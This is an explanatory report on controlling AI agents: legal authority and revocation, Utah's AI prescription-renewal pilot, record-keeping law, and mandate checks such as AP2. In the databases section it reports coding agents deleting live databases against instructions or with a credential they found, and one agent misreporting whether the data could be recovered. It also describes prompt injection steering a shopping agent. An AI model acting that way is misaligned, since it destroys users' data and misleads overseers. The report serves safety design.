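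These doctrines do not fit software perfectly, because a legal agent must be a person. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) cites the Restatement's example of a dog trained to fetch beer from a shopkeeper, who billed the owner. When the dog began making trips the owner did not want, the owner still had to pay. A chatbot, like the dog, can be a tool for making contracts. A court could therefore treat an AI agent's order as the company's own, or apply the rules on apparent authority by analogy. Treating the agent as a tool may be worse for the company, because the company could not then argue that the agent exceeded its authority.

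### An order accepted three minutes after the stop

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent has ordered from the same supplier every month for a year, and the manufacturer has paid every invoice. At 9:59 the agent adds a £60,000 order for 200 pumps to a queue of outgoing messages. At 10:00 the manufacturer discovers a fault and revokes the agent's credential. Nobody clears the queue, so the order goes out at 10:02. The supplier's software accepts it at 10:03.

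According to the American Law Institute, a representative's actual authority ends when the representative has notice of the revocation. That test makes little sense for software, so a court would probably find that the agent's actual authority ended at 10:00, when the manufacturer disabled its credential. Apparent authority lasts until the supplier can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has permission. At 10:03 the supplier knew of a year of paid orders and had no sign that anything had changed, so the manufacturer has probably made a contract, even though its kill switch worked.

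If the agent had sent the order at 9:58, the supplier's case would be stronger still, because the agent still had actual authority then. An offer normally stays open until it lapses or the supplier learns that the buyer has withdrawn it. The in-flight actions in the exposure formula therefore include every offer that a supplier can still accept. With 40 such orders open, the manufacturer could owe £2.4 million even if the kill switch worked instantly.

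The manufacturer would owe the full £60,000 if it kept the pumps. If it refused them and the supplier resold them for £50,000, the supplier could normally claim only £10,000 plus costs. If the pumps were custom-made and nobody else wanted them, the supplier could probably claim the whole price.

An email to the supplier at 10:01 might prevent the contract. Under section 15 of UETA, an electronic message counts as received when it enters a system the recipient uses for messages of that type, even if nobody has read it, so the manufacturer should use the address the supplier has designated for order notices. Section 15 fixes only the time of receipt, so a court would still have to decide whether the supplier's belief was unreasonable two minutes later. According to the official comments, a general broadcast does not count as sending a message, so a notice on the manufacturer's website would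 be weak evidence.

The contract could give more certainty by making orders binding only after the purchasing manager confirms them through a channel the agent cannot use. At 10:03 the supplier would have only an unconfirmed order, which the manufacturer could ignore. This protection weakens if the manufacturer regularly accepts deliveries on unconfirmed orders, because the supplier can argue that the manufacturer has waived the requirement.

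The supplier could also check a register of revoked agents before accepting. If the register listed the 10:00 revocation, the supplier could not reasonably believe that the agent still had permission. If the contract required a check and the supplier skipped it, the supplier would struggle to defend that belief. But a delay in updating the register can hurt the manufacturer. If the revocation appeared only at 10:05, the supplier could show that it had checked at 10:03 and found the permission valid.

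### Notice that software can read

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that combines such a register with automatic notice. Each agent is linked to a legally responsible person and carries a credential that other companies' software can check. When that person revokes the agent's authority, the system sends the revocation directly to the software of the companies the agent deals with, and that software then refuses the agent's requests. The register records the change afterwards. Separate timestamps show when the legal authority ended and when the agent actually stopped.

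Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage if a revocation does not arrive. If the purchasing agent's last credential was issued at 9:59 and lasted five minutes, the supplier could rely on it until 10:04 and the contract would probably stand. A two-minute credential would have expired at 10:01, before the order left the queue. But shorter lifetimes require more frequent renewals, so a failure of the renewal service can interrupt legitimate orders sooner.

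Revocation becomes more complicated when agents delegate work to agents at other companies. *VERA* (2026) proposes a way to withdraw one delegation without disabling agents that still have permission from another source. It represents the delegations as a network *G*, in which each link *e* passes authority from one participant to another. The agents that should lose their authority are:

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

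Here reach means all the agents connected to a valid source of authority, and the backslash means "except". Suppose the purchasing agent and a sales agent both use a carrier's booking agent. If the manufacturer withdraws the purchasing agent's delegation to the booking agent, the booking agent keeps its authority through the sales agent. A method that disabled everything below the withdrawn link would also stop legitimate sales deliveries, and one limited to the manufacturer's own systems could miss agents at other companies. The formula applies only when one valid source of authority is enough, so a task that needs two approvals requires a different rule. It also identifies only the agents that lose all authority, so the carrier must still refuse new bookings for the purchasing agent.

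These systems bind only the parties who join them. Blycha and colleagues suggest that companies agree by contract that a recorded revocation counts as notice, and decide who bears losses that occur before the notice arrives. They accept that a register entry can count as notice to outsiders only if legislation provides for it. A supplier who never joined could therefore still enforce the 10:03 order.

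Legislation could make a register entry count as notice to everyone, as entries in land registers do in many countries. Blycha and colleagues argue that ordinary notices are too slow for agents that deal with many companies at machine speed. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the case for the existing rule, which makes the principal responsible for managing how much authority its representative appears to have. If outsiders bore the risk that a representative lacked the authority it appeared to have, they might stop dealing with representatives. A duty to check the register would be easier to justify for a supplier whose software accepts orders in milliseconds than for a small shop that reads them by email.

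The proposal by Blycha and colleagues also lacks real-world testing, and they have yet to publish the detailed technical specification that different companies' systems would need. They acknowledge that outside tests cannot show whether a register publishes every record it holds. For now, a company that stops a purchasing agent also needs a current list of the agent's suppliers and a way to notify each of them individually at the same time.

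## Medical decisions and changes to regulated records

A patient cannot return a drug they have already taken. A medical error can also spread, because doctors, pharmacists and insurers act on what they find in a patient's record.

### Advising, drafting and committing

An advising agent gives a clinician information, such as a warning that a patient's kidney function has fallen. A drafting agent prepares an order, which has no effect until a clinician signs it. A committing agent sends the order without waiting for anyone to approve it.

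| Decision | Advice | Draft | Commit point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | A note that the patient's tablets run out on Friday | A renewal that waits for a doctor's signature | The pharmacy receives the prescription |
| Refusal of cover | A note that the request does not meet the insurer's criteria | A refusal letter that waits for a medical reviewer | The insurer sends its decision |
| Change of dose | A suggestion to halve the dose | A new order that waits in the chart | The order becomes active, so a nurse or pump can follow it |

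A prescriber can still ask the pharmacy to cancel a prescription after the commit point, but this only works if the pharmacy acts before the patient collects the drug. Having the agent draft rather than commit is safer only if the clinician examines the draft, but reviewers who see hundreds of similar drafts tend to approve them.

### Why stopping the agent can also do harm

A wrong payment shows up in the company's account within hours, but a wrong prescription may cause no symptoms for weeks. For example, the body removes the blood thinner apixaban partly through the kidneys. If an agent renews it for 90 days without noticing that the patient's kidneys are failing, the drug can build up and the patient may bleed in the second month. Monitoring that covers only the agent's actions would miss the error because the renewal would look ordinary.

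Detection time, which accounted for the largest part of the loss in the payments example, can therefore stretch to weeks. An agent that made 20 such renewals a day for 30 days would put 600 patients at risk before the first bleed led anyone to investigate. A kill switch would protect later patients, but someone would still have to contact the 600 and replace or stop their tablets.

However, stopping the agent can also harm patients, because it halts their prescription renewals. Metoprolol, a common heart drug, carries a US warning that suddenly stopping it can cause a heart attack in people with coronary disease. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Some of those patients forgot their tablets or could not afford them, so the figure doesn't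 show how many lives faster renewals would save.

Operators therefore need a substitute when they stop a renewal agent. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. An operator that stops its agent could refer patients to a pharmacist if they are about to run out, and pass the other requests to doctors.

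### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is testing an AI system that can renew prescriptions on its own. The state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, in October 2025, and the service began in January 2026. Utah agreed not to enforce state rules that would otherwise forbid the service. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

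The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits Doctronic's AI system to 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The system may not start a treatment, change one or renew a controlled drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports 191 permitted drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control.

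A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the prescription with data from Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system sends the renewal to the pharmacy, marked as the work of an AI. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor to review the renewal.

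The agreement reduces human review in three phases. A doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards, and from then on they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Only the first phase includes an approval gate, so by the time a later review reveals a mistake, the patient may already be taking the drug. The agreement also lists performance measures, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no score that the system must reach before the next phase.

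TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports five months of results from a state data sheet. The system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

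Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend 720 renewals, and doctors would want more information before about 65 of them. Without a gate, those 65 would go straight to the pharmacy. Most would probably do no harm, and doctors also disagree among themselves. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, doctors agreed with the system as often as with one another. Another 87 or so patients would wait for a doctor unnecessarily because the system is cautious.

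A more serious limitation of the 91% figure is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a hospital had stopped the drug the week before and that information didn't show it, the reviewing doctor might not know. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that dispensing data can show a prescription as active after a doctor has discontinued it, and that the data lack recent test results, blood pressure and new diagnoses.

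The office still recommended encouraging patients to share their full health record rather than requiring them to. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and noted that emergency doctors, telehealth companies and pharmacists often work without the full record too. But it accepted that emergency doctors can at least examine the patient, and that missing information matters most for chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

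The office also argued that the full record would add little because Doctronic's list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum proposed blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, and current laboratory results before the release of apixaban and two other drugs that prevent clots. All four drugs were on the list, which weakens the argument.

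For the clot-preventing drugs, the office wanted the system to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations before every renewal, and to send the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any question. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. According to the state's slides, one drug came off the list, but HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) says two did.

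The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. Doctors were still authorising every renewal, so this is weak evidence of how the system would perform alone. Three months is also a short time to notice harm from a 90-day supply. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

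The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in an April letter to suspend the pilot, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state refused a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time for any reason. This would end Doctronic's protection from enforcement but would not recall a renewal that a pharmacy had already received.

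Patients also need to know who is responsible for a mistake. Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be liable for medical malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but a patient who read only the terms might have concluded that they had no legal remedies.

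In October 2026, Utah extended the experiment to a second renewal service, August AI, which covers about 148 medicines (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI serves only stable adults and screens them for suicidal thoughts (Holland & Knight, 2026, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*). Unlike Doctronic under its original agreement, August AI needs the regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight.

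Another company, Nolla Health, lets its AI write first-time prescriptions, but only for eight acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. A doctor reviews the prescriptions before they are issued for the first 100 patients, weekly after they are issued for the next 400, and then in monthly samples of at least 10%. Nolla's system has more authority than Doctronic's but prescribes much less dangerous drugs, so a mistake should usually cause irritation rather than a bleed or an irregular heartbeat.

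### Refusals of cover in California

California's law SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health plans and insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history.

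An insurer can therefore let an agent approve a knee scan automatically or draft a refusal, but a qualified professional must finalize the refusal. The law also bars software from relying solely on group data. For example, an agent could not refuse a third week of rehabilitation just because most patients leave after two.

This arrangement suits insurance, where a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money but a wrong refusal can deprive the patient of treatment. It doesn't carry over directly to prescribing, where a wrong approval can injure the patient. The word "delay" also matters if the insurer has to stop its agent. California generally gives insurers five business days to decide a request for advance approval of care, and 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. An insurer that switches off its agent still has to meet those deadlines, so it needs enough human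 reviewers to take over the pending requests.

SB 1120 does not cover employers' self-funded health plans, which federal law largely shields from state insurance rules. It also sets no minimum time for a review, so a physician who confirms a drafted refusal after a few seconds may technically comply without giving the patient much protection.

### How accurately agents write to health records

Prescribing pilots depend on the agent using the record correctly, and writing to a record is harder than reading one. Yixing Jiang and colleagues at Stanford tested both in MedAgentBench (2025), a simulated hospital record system with 100 realistic patient profiles and 300 tasks written by physicians. In some tasks, the agent had to find a fact, such as a patient's latest magnesium level. In others, it had to act, for example by recording a blood pressure or ordering potassium if a test result was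 low, with the dose based on the result.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about 70% of the tasks. It failed 15% of those that only required information and 46% of those that required an action (69 of 150). The 46% is not a rate of harm to patients, because some failures were only format errors that a real system would reject. The benchmark also counted a task as failed if any part was wrong, so a misplaced timestamp would count the same as a dangerous dose.

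These models are now old, and redesigned agents with better tools have since scored above 90% on the same tasks. But a high score on a fixed set of 300 tasks does not show how an agent handles contradictory letters, duplicate patients and missing results. Even with a 2% error rate, an agent making 1,000 changes a day in a clinic would get 20 of them wrong.

### What the law protects in a record

Record laws allow corrections but require the earlier entry to remain readable, so that inspectors can see how a record has changed. If an inspector at a drug factory finds a purity result of 98%, for example, they need to know whether it was first recorded as 91% and, if so, who changed it, when and why.

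In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 sets conditions for electronic records that other FDA rules require, such as those on drug manufacturing and clinical trials. It requires a secure, computer-generated log, called an audit trail, with the date and time of every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes must not obscure earlier information, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself. An agent that replaces a recorded value of 91 with 98 and does not preserve the 91 breaks this rule, even if 98 is correct. The FDA said in 2003 that it would not enforce the audit-trail provision strictly in every case, but companies must still follow the underlying rules for each type of record.

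Part 11 also governs electronic signatures. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Each signature must belong to one person. It must also stay linked to its record so that nobody can copy it to another record by ordinary means. An agent that signs with an employee's password therefore creates false evidence that the employee approved the entry. The agent should write under its own account, and an employee should sign separately after checking the entry.

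The European Union's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for medicines cover computer systems in Annex 11. Its 2011 text says that companies should also document why they changed or deleted relevant data, and it leaves the design of the audit trail to a risk assessment. In July 2025 the European Commission published a stricter draft revision, under which the system would prompt users for the reason whenever they change a value.

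An agent can generate a plausible reason for any change to a record, but that reason may not be what led to the change. The audit trail is more useful if it stores the stated reason along with the document the agent read, the instruction it received and the model version. An investigator can then check the reason against this evidence.

The Commission also published a draft Annex 22 on AI in July 2025. In critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft would allow only models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. It says generative AI and large language models should not perform these tasks, but they could help with less critical work if qualified staff checked that the output was suitable. Under this draft, a language-model agent could help write a training document but should not decide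 whether to release a batch of medicine.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 gives US brokerages two ways to preserve electronic records. The first is storage that nobody can rewrite or erase. The second, which the Commission added in 2022, is a complete audit trail of changes and deletions from which the firm can recreate the original record. The trail must show when each change or deletion was made and, where applicable, who was responsible. Firms must keep many of these records for three or six years.

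Audit trails and storage that nobody can erase both limit what an agent can destroy. In such storage, a wrong trade entry remains, but so does the correct entry that preceded it. An audit trail gives the same protection only if the agent has no permission to alter it.

### Correcting a false allergy

A preserved history helps staff find an error, but other people may already have acted on the error. Suppose a clinic's agent reads incoming letters and updates patients' charts. At 9:00 on Monday, the agent reads that a patient's mother had a severe reaction to penicillin and records the allergy as the patient's own. Five minutes later, the clinic's system sends the new entry to a hospital and a pharmacy.

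On Tuesday the hospital's software warns against the usual antibiotic for the patient's knee operation, so the surgeon chooses another. This is a sensible decision, but the record behind the warning is false, and the patient may be worse off. Kimberly Blumenthal and colleagues found in 2018 that surgical patients with a recorded penicillin allergy had about 50% higher odds of a wound infection, because they received second-choice antibiotics.

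On Thursday the patient tells a nurse that she has taken penicillin many times. The clinic first stops the agent from writing further allergies. It should then correct Monday's entry without deleting it, because that entry explains the surgeon's choice. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, has the status "entered in error" for this purpose. A clinician adds a new version of the entry with that status, their name, the time, the reason and a link to the letter. The chart now shows no active penicillin allergy, but its history still shows what the hospital received on Monday.

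The clinic then uses its logs to find out who received or opened the entry. It tells the surgeon, who may want to watch the wound more closely, and asks the hospital and pharmacy to correct their copies. It also has to check that they did, because if the hospital keeps the false allergy and later sends its records back, the clinic's software may import the error again.

US privacy law requires some of this. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), patients can ask a clinic to amend a wrong record, and the clinic normally has 60 days to act. If it accepts the request, it must attach or link the amendment to the record. It must also make reasonable efforts to inform the people the patient names, and anyone else it knows has the information and might harm the patient by relying on it. Sixty days is too long for a patient with surgery on Tuesday, so the clinic should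 telephone the hospital as soon as it finds the error.

The work of correcting records grows quickly when an agent repeats the mistake. An agent working at the pace of the one that wrongly closed bank accounts would record 78 false allergies before it stopped. If the hospital and the pharmacy each held a copy of every entry, staff would have to correct 234 entries and every decision that relied on them. Removing a real allergy is more urgent to fix, because the next dose could kill the patient.

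### Two databases deleted by coding agents

Two well-known deletions show why the earlier version of a record must be stored where the agent cannot reach it. Neither involved medical records or records that a statute required the company to keep.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account on X, the agent deleted the live database after he had told it to make no changes without permission. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore it, but he recovered the data with Replit's rollback function, because the platform had kept an earlier state that the deletion did not affect. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

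In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, described a worse failure. He had been using Cursor, a coding tool, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database at Railway, its hosting company. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions.

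The deletion took one request and about nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups with the volume, so the same request removed both. Crane's newest separate copy was three months old, and his staff began to reconstruct customers' bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data from disaster backups that customers could not access. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the request had gone through an older interface that lacked the usual delay before deletion, and that Railway had since added the delay.

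Lemkin could restore his data himself, but Crane depended on a backup he didn't know he could use. In both cases the agent's account of the damage was a poor guide to what could be recovered. A brokerage that stored its required records the way PocketOS stored its bookings would probably have violated Rule 17a-4 before any agent touched them, because the rule also requires a backup system or equivalent redundancy.

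## Mandates, limits and rules checked before an action

A rule against deleting live databases could have prevented both incidents if software outside the agents had enforced it. Such a rule check runs before the commit point and compares each action an agent requests with what the agent is allowed to do, without asking a person.

### Permit, escalate or deny

The check needs the agent's identity, its mandate, the exact action and the running totals that count towards its limits. It has to read the tool call itself, because the model's description of the call may be wrong. If the agent reports a payment to a regular supplier but the call contains an unfamiliar account number, the check must use the account number.

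Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, designs such a check around a signed mandate. The mandate names the agent, the person or company that grants the permission, the period of validity and any conditions, such as permitted hours. It also contains a list of grants. Each grant covers one tool and can limit the tool's parameters, such as the payee and the amount, and the total over a period. It also states whether the agent may act automatically, must wait for a person's confirmation or may not act at all. For every tool call, the check gives one of three answers:

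- Permit, if a grant covers the call and lets the agent act automatically.
- Escalate, if a grant covers the call but requires a person's confirmation.
- Deny, in every other case.

A grant covers a call only if the signatures are valid, the mandate is in force, its conditions hold, the call's tool and parameters match the grant, and the agent has not used up the total the grant allows. The check therefore blocks a call with an unknown tool or an expired mandate even if no rule forbids it.

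The supplier-payments agent's mandate might contain these grants:

| Action | Limits | Answer within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an approved supplier | Up to £1,000 per payment and £20,000 a day in total | Permit |
| Pay an approved supplier | Over £1,000 and up to £10,000 per payment | Escalate |
| Change a supplier's bank details | None | Deny |

A £400 payment goes through, a £4,000 payment waits for a person to confirm it, and the check blocks a £15,000 payment because no grant covers it. The grants must not overlap. If one grant permitted a £900 payment automatically and another required confirmation for it, Racioppi's formula would permit the payment without confirmation, because a single automatic grant is enough.

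No language model takes part in the decision, because prompt injection could mislead it, and the same text could also mislead a second model checking the first. Comparing £4,000 with £1,000 gives the same result whatever text the invoice contains. Racioppi also restricts the limits to a few simple forms, such as numerical ranges and lists of allowed values, so that an auditor can explain each one in a single line.

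The check runs on a proxy, a server between the agent and its tools, and the tools accept connections only from that proxy. Without this restriction, an agent could avoid the check by using another credential, like the access key the PocketOS agent found.

To revoke a mandate, its owner signs a revocation, which the system sends to every proxy. A proxy fails closed, blocking payments and other actions, if its information about revocations is older than a set limit. With a limit of 60 seconds, a looping agent that pays £800 a second could spend up to £48,000 if the revocation never arrived. A shorter limit would reduce that loss, but briefer network faults would then stop legitimate payments.

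Mandato is still being built, and Racioppi reports no measurements. In 95% of automatic decisions, it is meant to add a delay of no more than 5% of a typical tool call's duration.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Mandato checks an agent's actions inside one organisation. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets merchants and payment companies check an agent's mandate too. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, now at version 0.2, defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate states what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate states how the agent may pay and goes to the credential provider, which holds the user's payment details, and to others that process the payment. Older descriptions of AP2 call the open checkout mandate an intent mandate and the closed checkout mandate a cart mandate.

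A closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. An open mandate sets limits within which the agent can choose a purchase later.

If the user is present, the agent first fills a basket and the merchant signs a list of the goods and prices. The agent passes this list to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model. The user reviews the purchase there and approves it, for instance with a fingerprint, which creates a signed checkout mandate and a signed payment mandate. Both mandates are closed, and both contain a hash of the merchant's list, which is a short code calculated from its contents. Changing the list would change the hash, so the agent cannot use the approval for a different basket.

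If the user does not want to stay for the purchase, they sign open mandates instead. One of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The open mandates contain the user's limits and identify the agent's signing key. When the price drops, the agent signs closed mandates for that purchase and presents them together with the open ones. The merchant checks the basket against the user's limits, and the credential provider checks the payment. If their software does not recognise a limit, the check fails. A merchant who is unsure what the user wanted can ask the user to come back and confirm.

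AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. It therefore requires ordinary code to perform these checks, as Mandato does.

AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent has had enough time for its task, and the mandates in its examples last one hour. But it also allows recurring payments, and a mandate for 12 monthly payments has to stay valid for about 11 months, during which the user may well change their mind.

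AP2's documentation doesn't explain how to revoke a mandate early. It recommends that the shopping agent give users a way to manage active mandates, but this is little help if the agent is faulty. Managing mandates through a separate app, such as a digital wallet, is outside the documentation's scope. AP2's credential format may not solve the problem either, because *SD-JWT VC* (2024), an early draft of the format from the internet standards body IETF, makes revocation information optional. Anyone who needs to stop an AP2 agent quickly should therefore find out beforehand whether their credential provider can refuse its mandates.

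### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the user's key approved this exact text and that nobody has changed it since. Together with the later checks, it can show that a purchase stayed within the user's limits, but not that the user read the text carefully or that the purchase was wise.

Racioppi writes that constraints limit an agent's authority but not its judgment. Suppose a user signs a mandate for headphones costing up to $200, and hidden instructions on a shop's product page lead the agent to pay $199 for a pair that other shops sell for $80. Every signature is valid and the payment is within the limit, so the mandate caps the user's loss but does not prevent it.

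In a dispute, a merchant can also use the signature as evidence that the user authorised a $199 purchase, much as a bank can point to a correct password. American Express has promised to protect cardholders from charges caused by registered agents' errors, but according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), cardholders may be unable to claim if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. A user who wants this protection should specify a model and a maximum price.

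A signature on an agent's action is weaker evidence of human review than a signature on a user's instruction. IETF's *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), a draft specification for limited permissions, warns that a signed receipt from a machine is not in itself evidence that a human reviewed anything. An auditor who finds 1,560 signed payment receipts from the looping agent can conclude only that the agent had permission to make the payments.

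### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to let merchants, card issuers and payment networks confirm what a user approved without relying on the agent company's logs. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, says that AP2 defines how the participants communicate a permission, while Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it. Verifiable Intent links the user to a signing key, records the limits and shows each participant only the details it needs. For example, a merchant might see the goods, while the card issuer might see the amount.

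*Verifiable Intent*, the project's public repository from agent-intent, describes two modes that resemble AP2's. In immediate mode, the user confirms the final purchase and the agent only forwards the approval. In autonomous mode, the user sets limits, and the agent chooses the goods and adds its own signed layer to the record.

These limits describe details of the purchase, such as the goods, price and card. A separate IETF draft notes that they omit outside conditions, such as whether the account has enough money, and proposes a way to add them. The supplier-payments agent would need something similar for a rule like "pay only if the goods have arrived".

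The FIDO Alliance is an industry association known for passkeys, which replace passwords. In April 2026 it received AP2 and Verifiable Intent to develop into shared standards. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on payments. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair another group, which is working on how users delegate tasks to agents and how services tell a user's actions from an agent's.

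Other companies are working on the same problem. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has published a draft framework for comment. American Express published its own on 13 October 2026, but ABC Money reports that nobody is using it in live payments yet. Without a common standard, an agent may spend more than the user intended. If a user who wants to spend at most $500 sets that limit in each of two systems that do not share totals, the agent can spend $1,000.

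### Why limits must be cumulative

The same problem can arise within a single system. Suppose a user asks an agent for one pair of headphones. The agent has two sub-agents search different shops and allows each of them one purchase. Each finds a good offer and buys a pair. The response to the second purchase times out, so that sub-agent tries again and buys a third pair. Every request passes the one-purchase limit because the check counts each sub-agent separately and omits the purchase whose response never arrived.

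The system should therefore keep one count for each user task, so that sub-agents and retries share it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that checking the initial call cannot solve this problem, because delegated agents can keep working after the plan changes and a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown.

A company can divide a budget among sub-agents or let them share it. Two sub-agents with £10,000 each cannot spend more than £20,000 together, even if they never communicate, but one may run out while the other has money left. A shared total avoids this, but every sub-agent then depends on the service that keeps the total. AP2 supports budgets but leaves delegation between agents outside its current scope. Racioppi lists how quotas interact with delegation as an open design question.

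For the supplier-payments agent, the rule for each automatic payment is:

total already used + new payment ≤ £20,000

If the loop starts when the total is zero, it makes 50 payments of £400 in 25 seconds. The check refuses the 51st because it would bring the total to £20,400. The limit reduces the loss from £624,000 to £20,000, about 97%, without anyone having to notice the fault. The refusal can also trigger an alert, more than nine minutes earlier than in the original example, where monitoring raised one only after 600 seconds.

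Legitimate payments count towards the same limit. If the agent had already paid £12,000 that day, the loop would stop after 20 payments and cost £8,000, but genuine invoices would have to wait. A company that pays £60,000 of small invoices at the end of each month needs a higher limit on that day, which would also let a loop spend more.

If the daily total resets at midnight, a loop that starts 25 seconds earlier can spend £20,000 before midnight and another £20,000 after it. A rolling limit, which always counts the previous 24 hours, prevents this. Both kinds of limit need a clock that the agent cannot change.

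### Reserving the money and recognising a retry

A cumulative limit can also fail if several requests arrive at once. Suppose the agent has spent £19,600 of its £20,000 limit and two sub-agents each request a £400 payment. If both checks read the total before either payment updates it, both payments pass and the total reaches £20,400. With 100 simultaneous requests for £400, it could reach £59,600.

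To prevent this, the check has to reserve the money before it permits the payment. It compares the new amount with the limit and adds it to the total in one indivisible step, so the total is already £20,000 when it checks the second request, which fails. The reservation becomes permanent if the payment succeeds and is released if the payment definitely fails. If the outcome is unknown, the money should stay reserved until someone finds out what happened, which a later section covers. *EP Bounded Capabilities* requires reservations to be durable, meaning they must survive a crash. If a restart erased them, the agent could spend the same budget again.

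A reservation keeps the agent within its budget but does not prevent duplicate payments. The looping agent could reserve £400 for the same invoice 50 times. An idempotency key is a unique code that prevents duplicate payments. The runtime attaches the key to the payment, and the payment service stores it with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again.

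The code must identify the payment, not the attempt. If the runtime created a new code for every retry, the service would process each retry as a new payment. The runtime could instead derive the code from the supplier and the invoice number. The loop's repeated requests would then carry codes the service had already recorded, and the service would not pay the same invoice twice.

The company would still need the £20,000 limit, because many payment services keep idempotency keys only for a limited time and some do not support them at all. The same invoice might also arrive twice under different numbers. Instalments create the opposite problem, because two genuine payments for one invoice need different keys.

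Under AP2, an agent that wants to retry may not present another open mandate until it has received a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. After a timeout it has no receipt, so it has to wait. Enforcement depends largely on the shopping agent's own software, because credential providers and payment processors are allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping mandates. This is a weakness because the protocol treats agents as potential attackers.

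### Which rules a check can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced before an action, however good the software is. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a check can stop every violation without ever blocking an agent that follows the rule only if two conditions hold. Every violation must become definite at a particular action, and the check must be able to recognise that action from the information it has stored.

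A daily limit per recipient meets this condition, because the check can add up earlier payments and refuse a new one that would exceed the limit. A ban on sending anything after the user revokes access also meets it.

Ray's check cannot enforce the rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" because it must answer as soon as the agent requests the payment, before the confirmation arrives. If the check permits the payment, the confirmation may never come, and nobody can take the payment back. If it refuses, it may block an agent that would have confirmed a moment later. Software that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule. A company can often solve the problem by requiring confirmation before payment.

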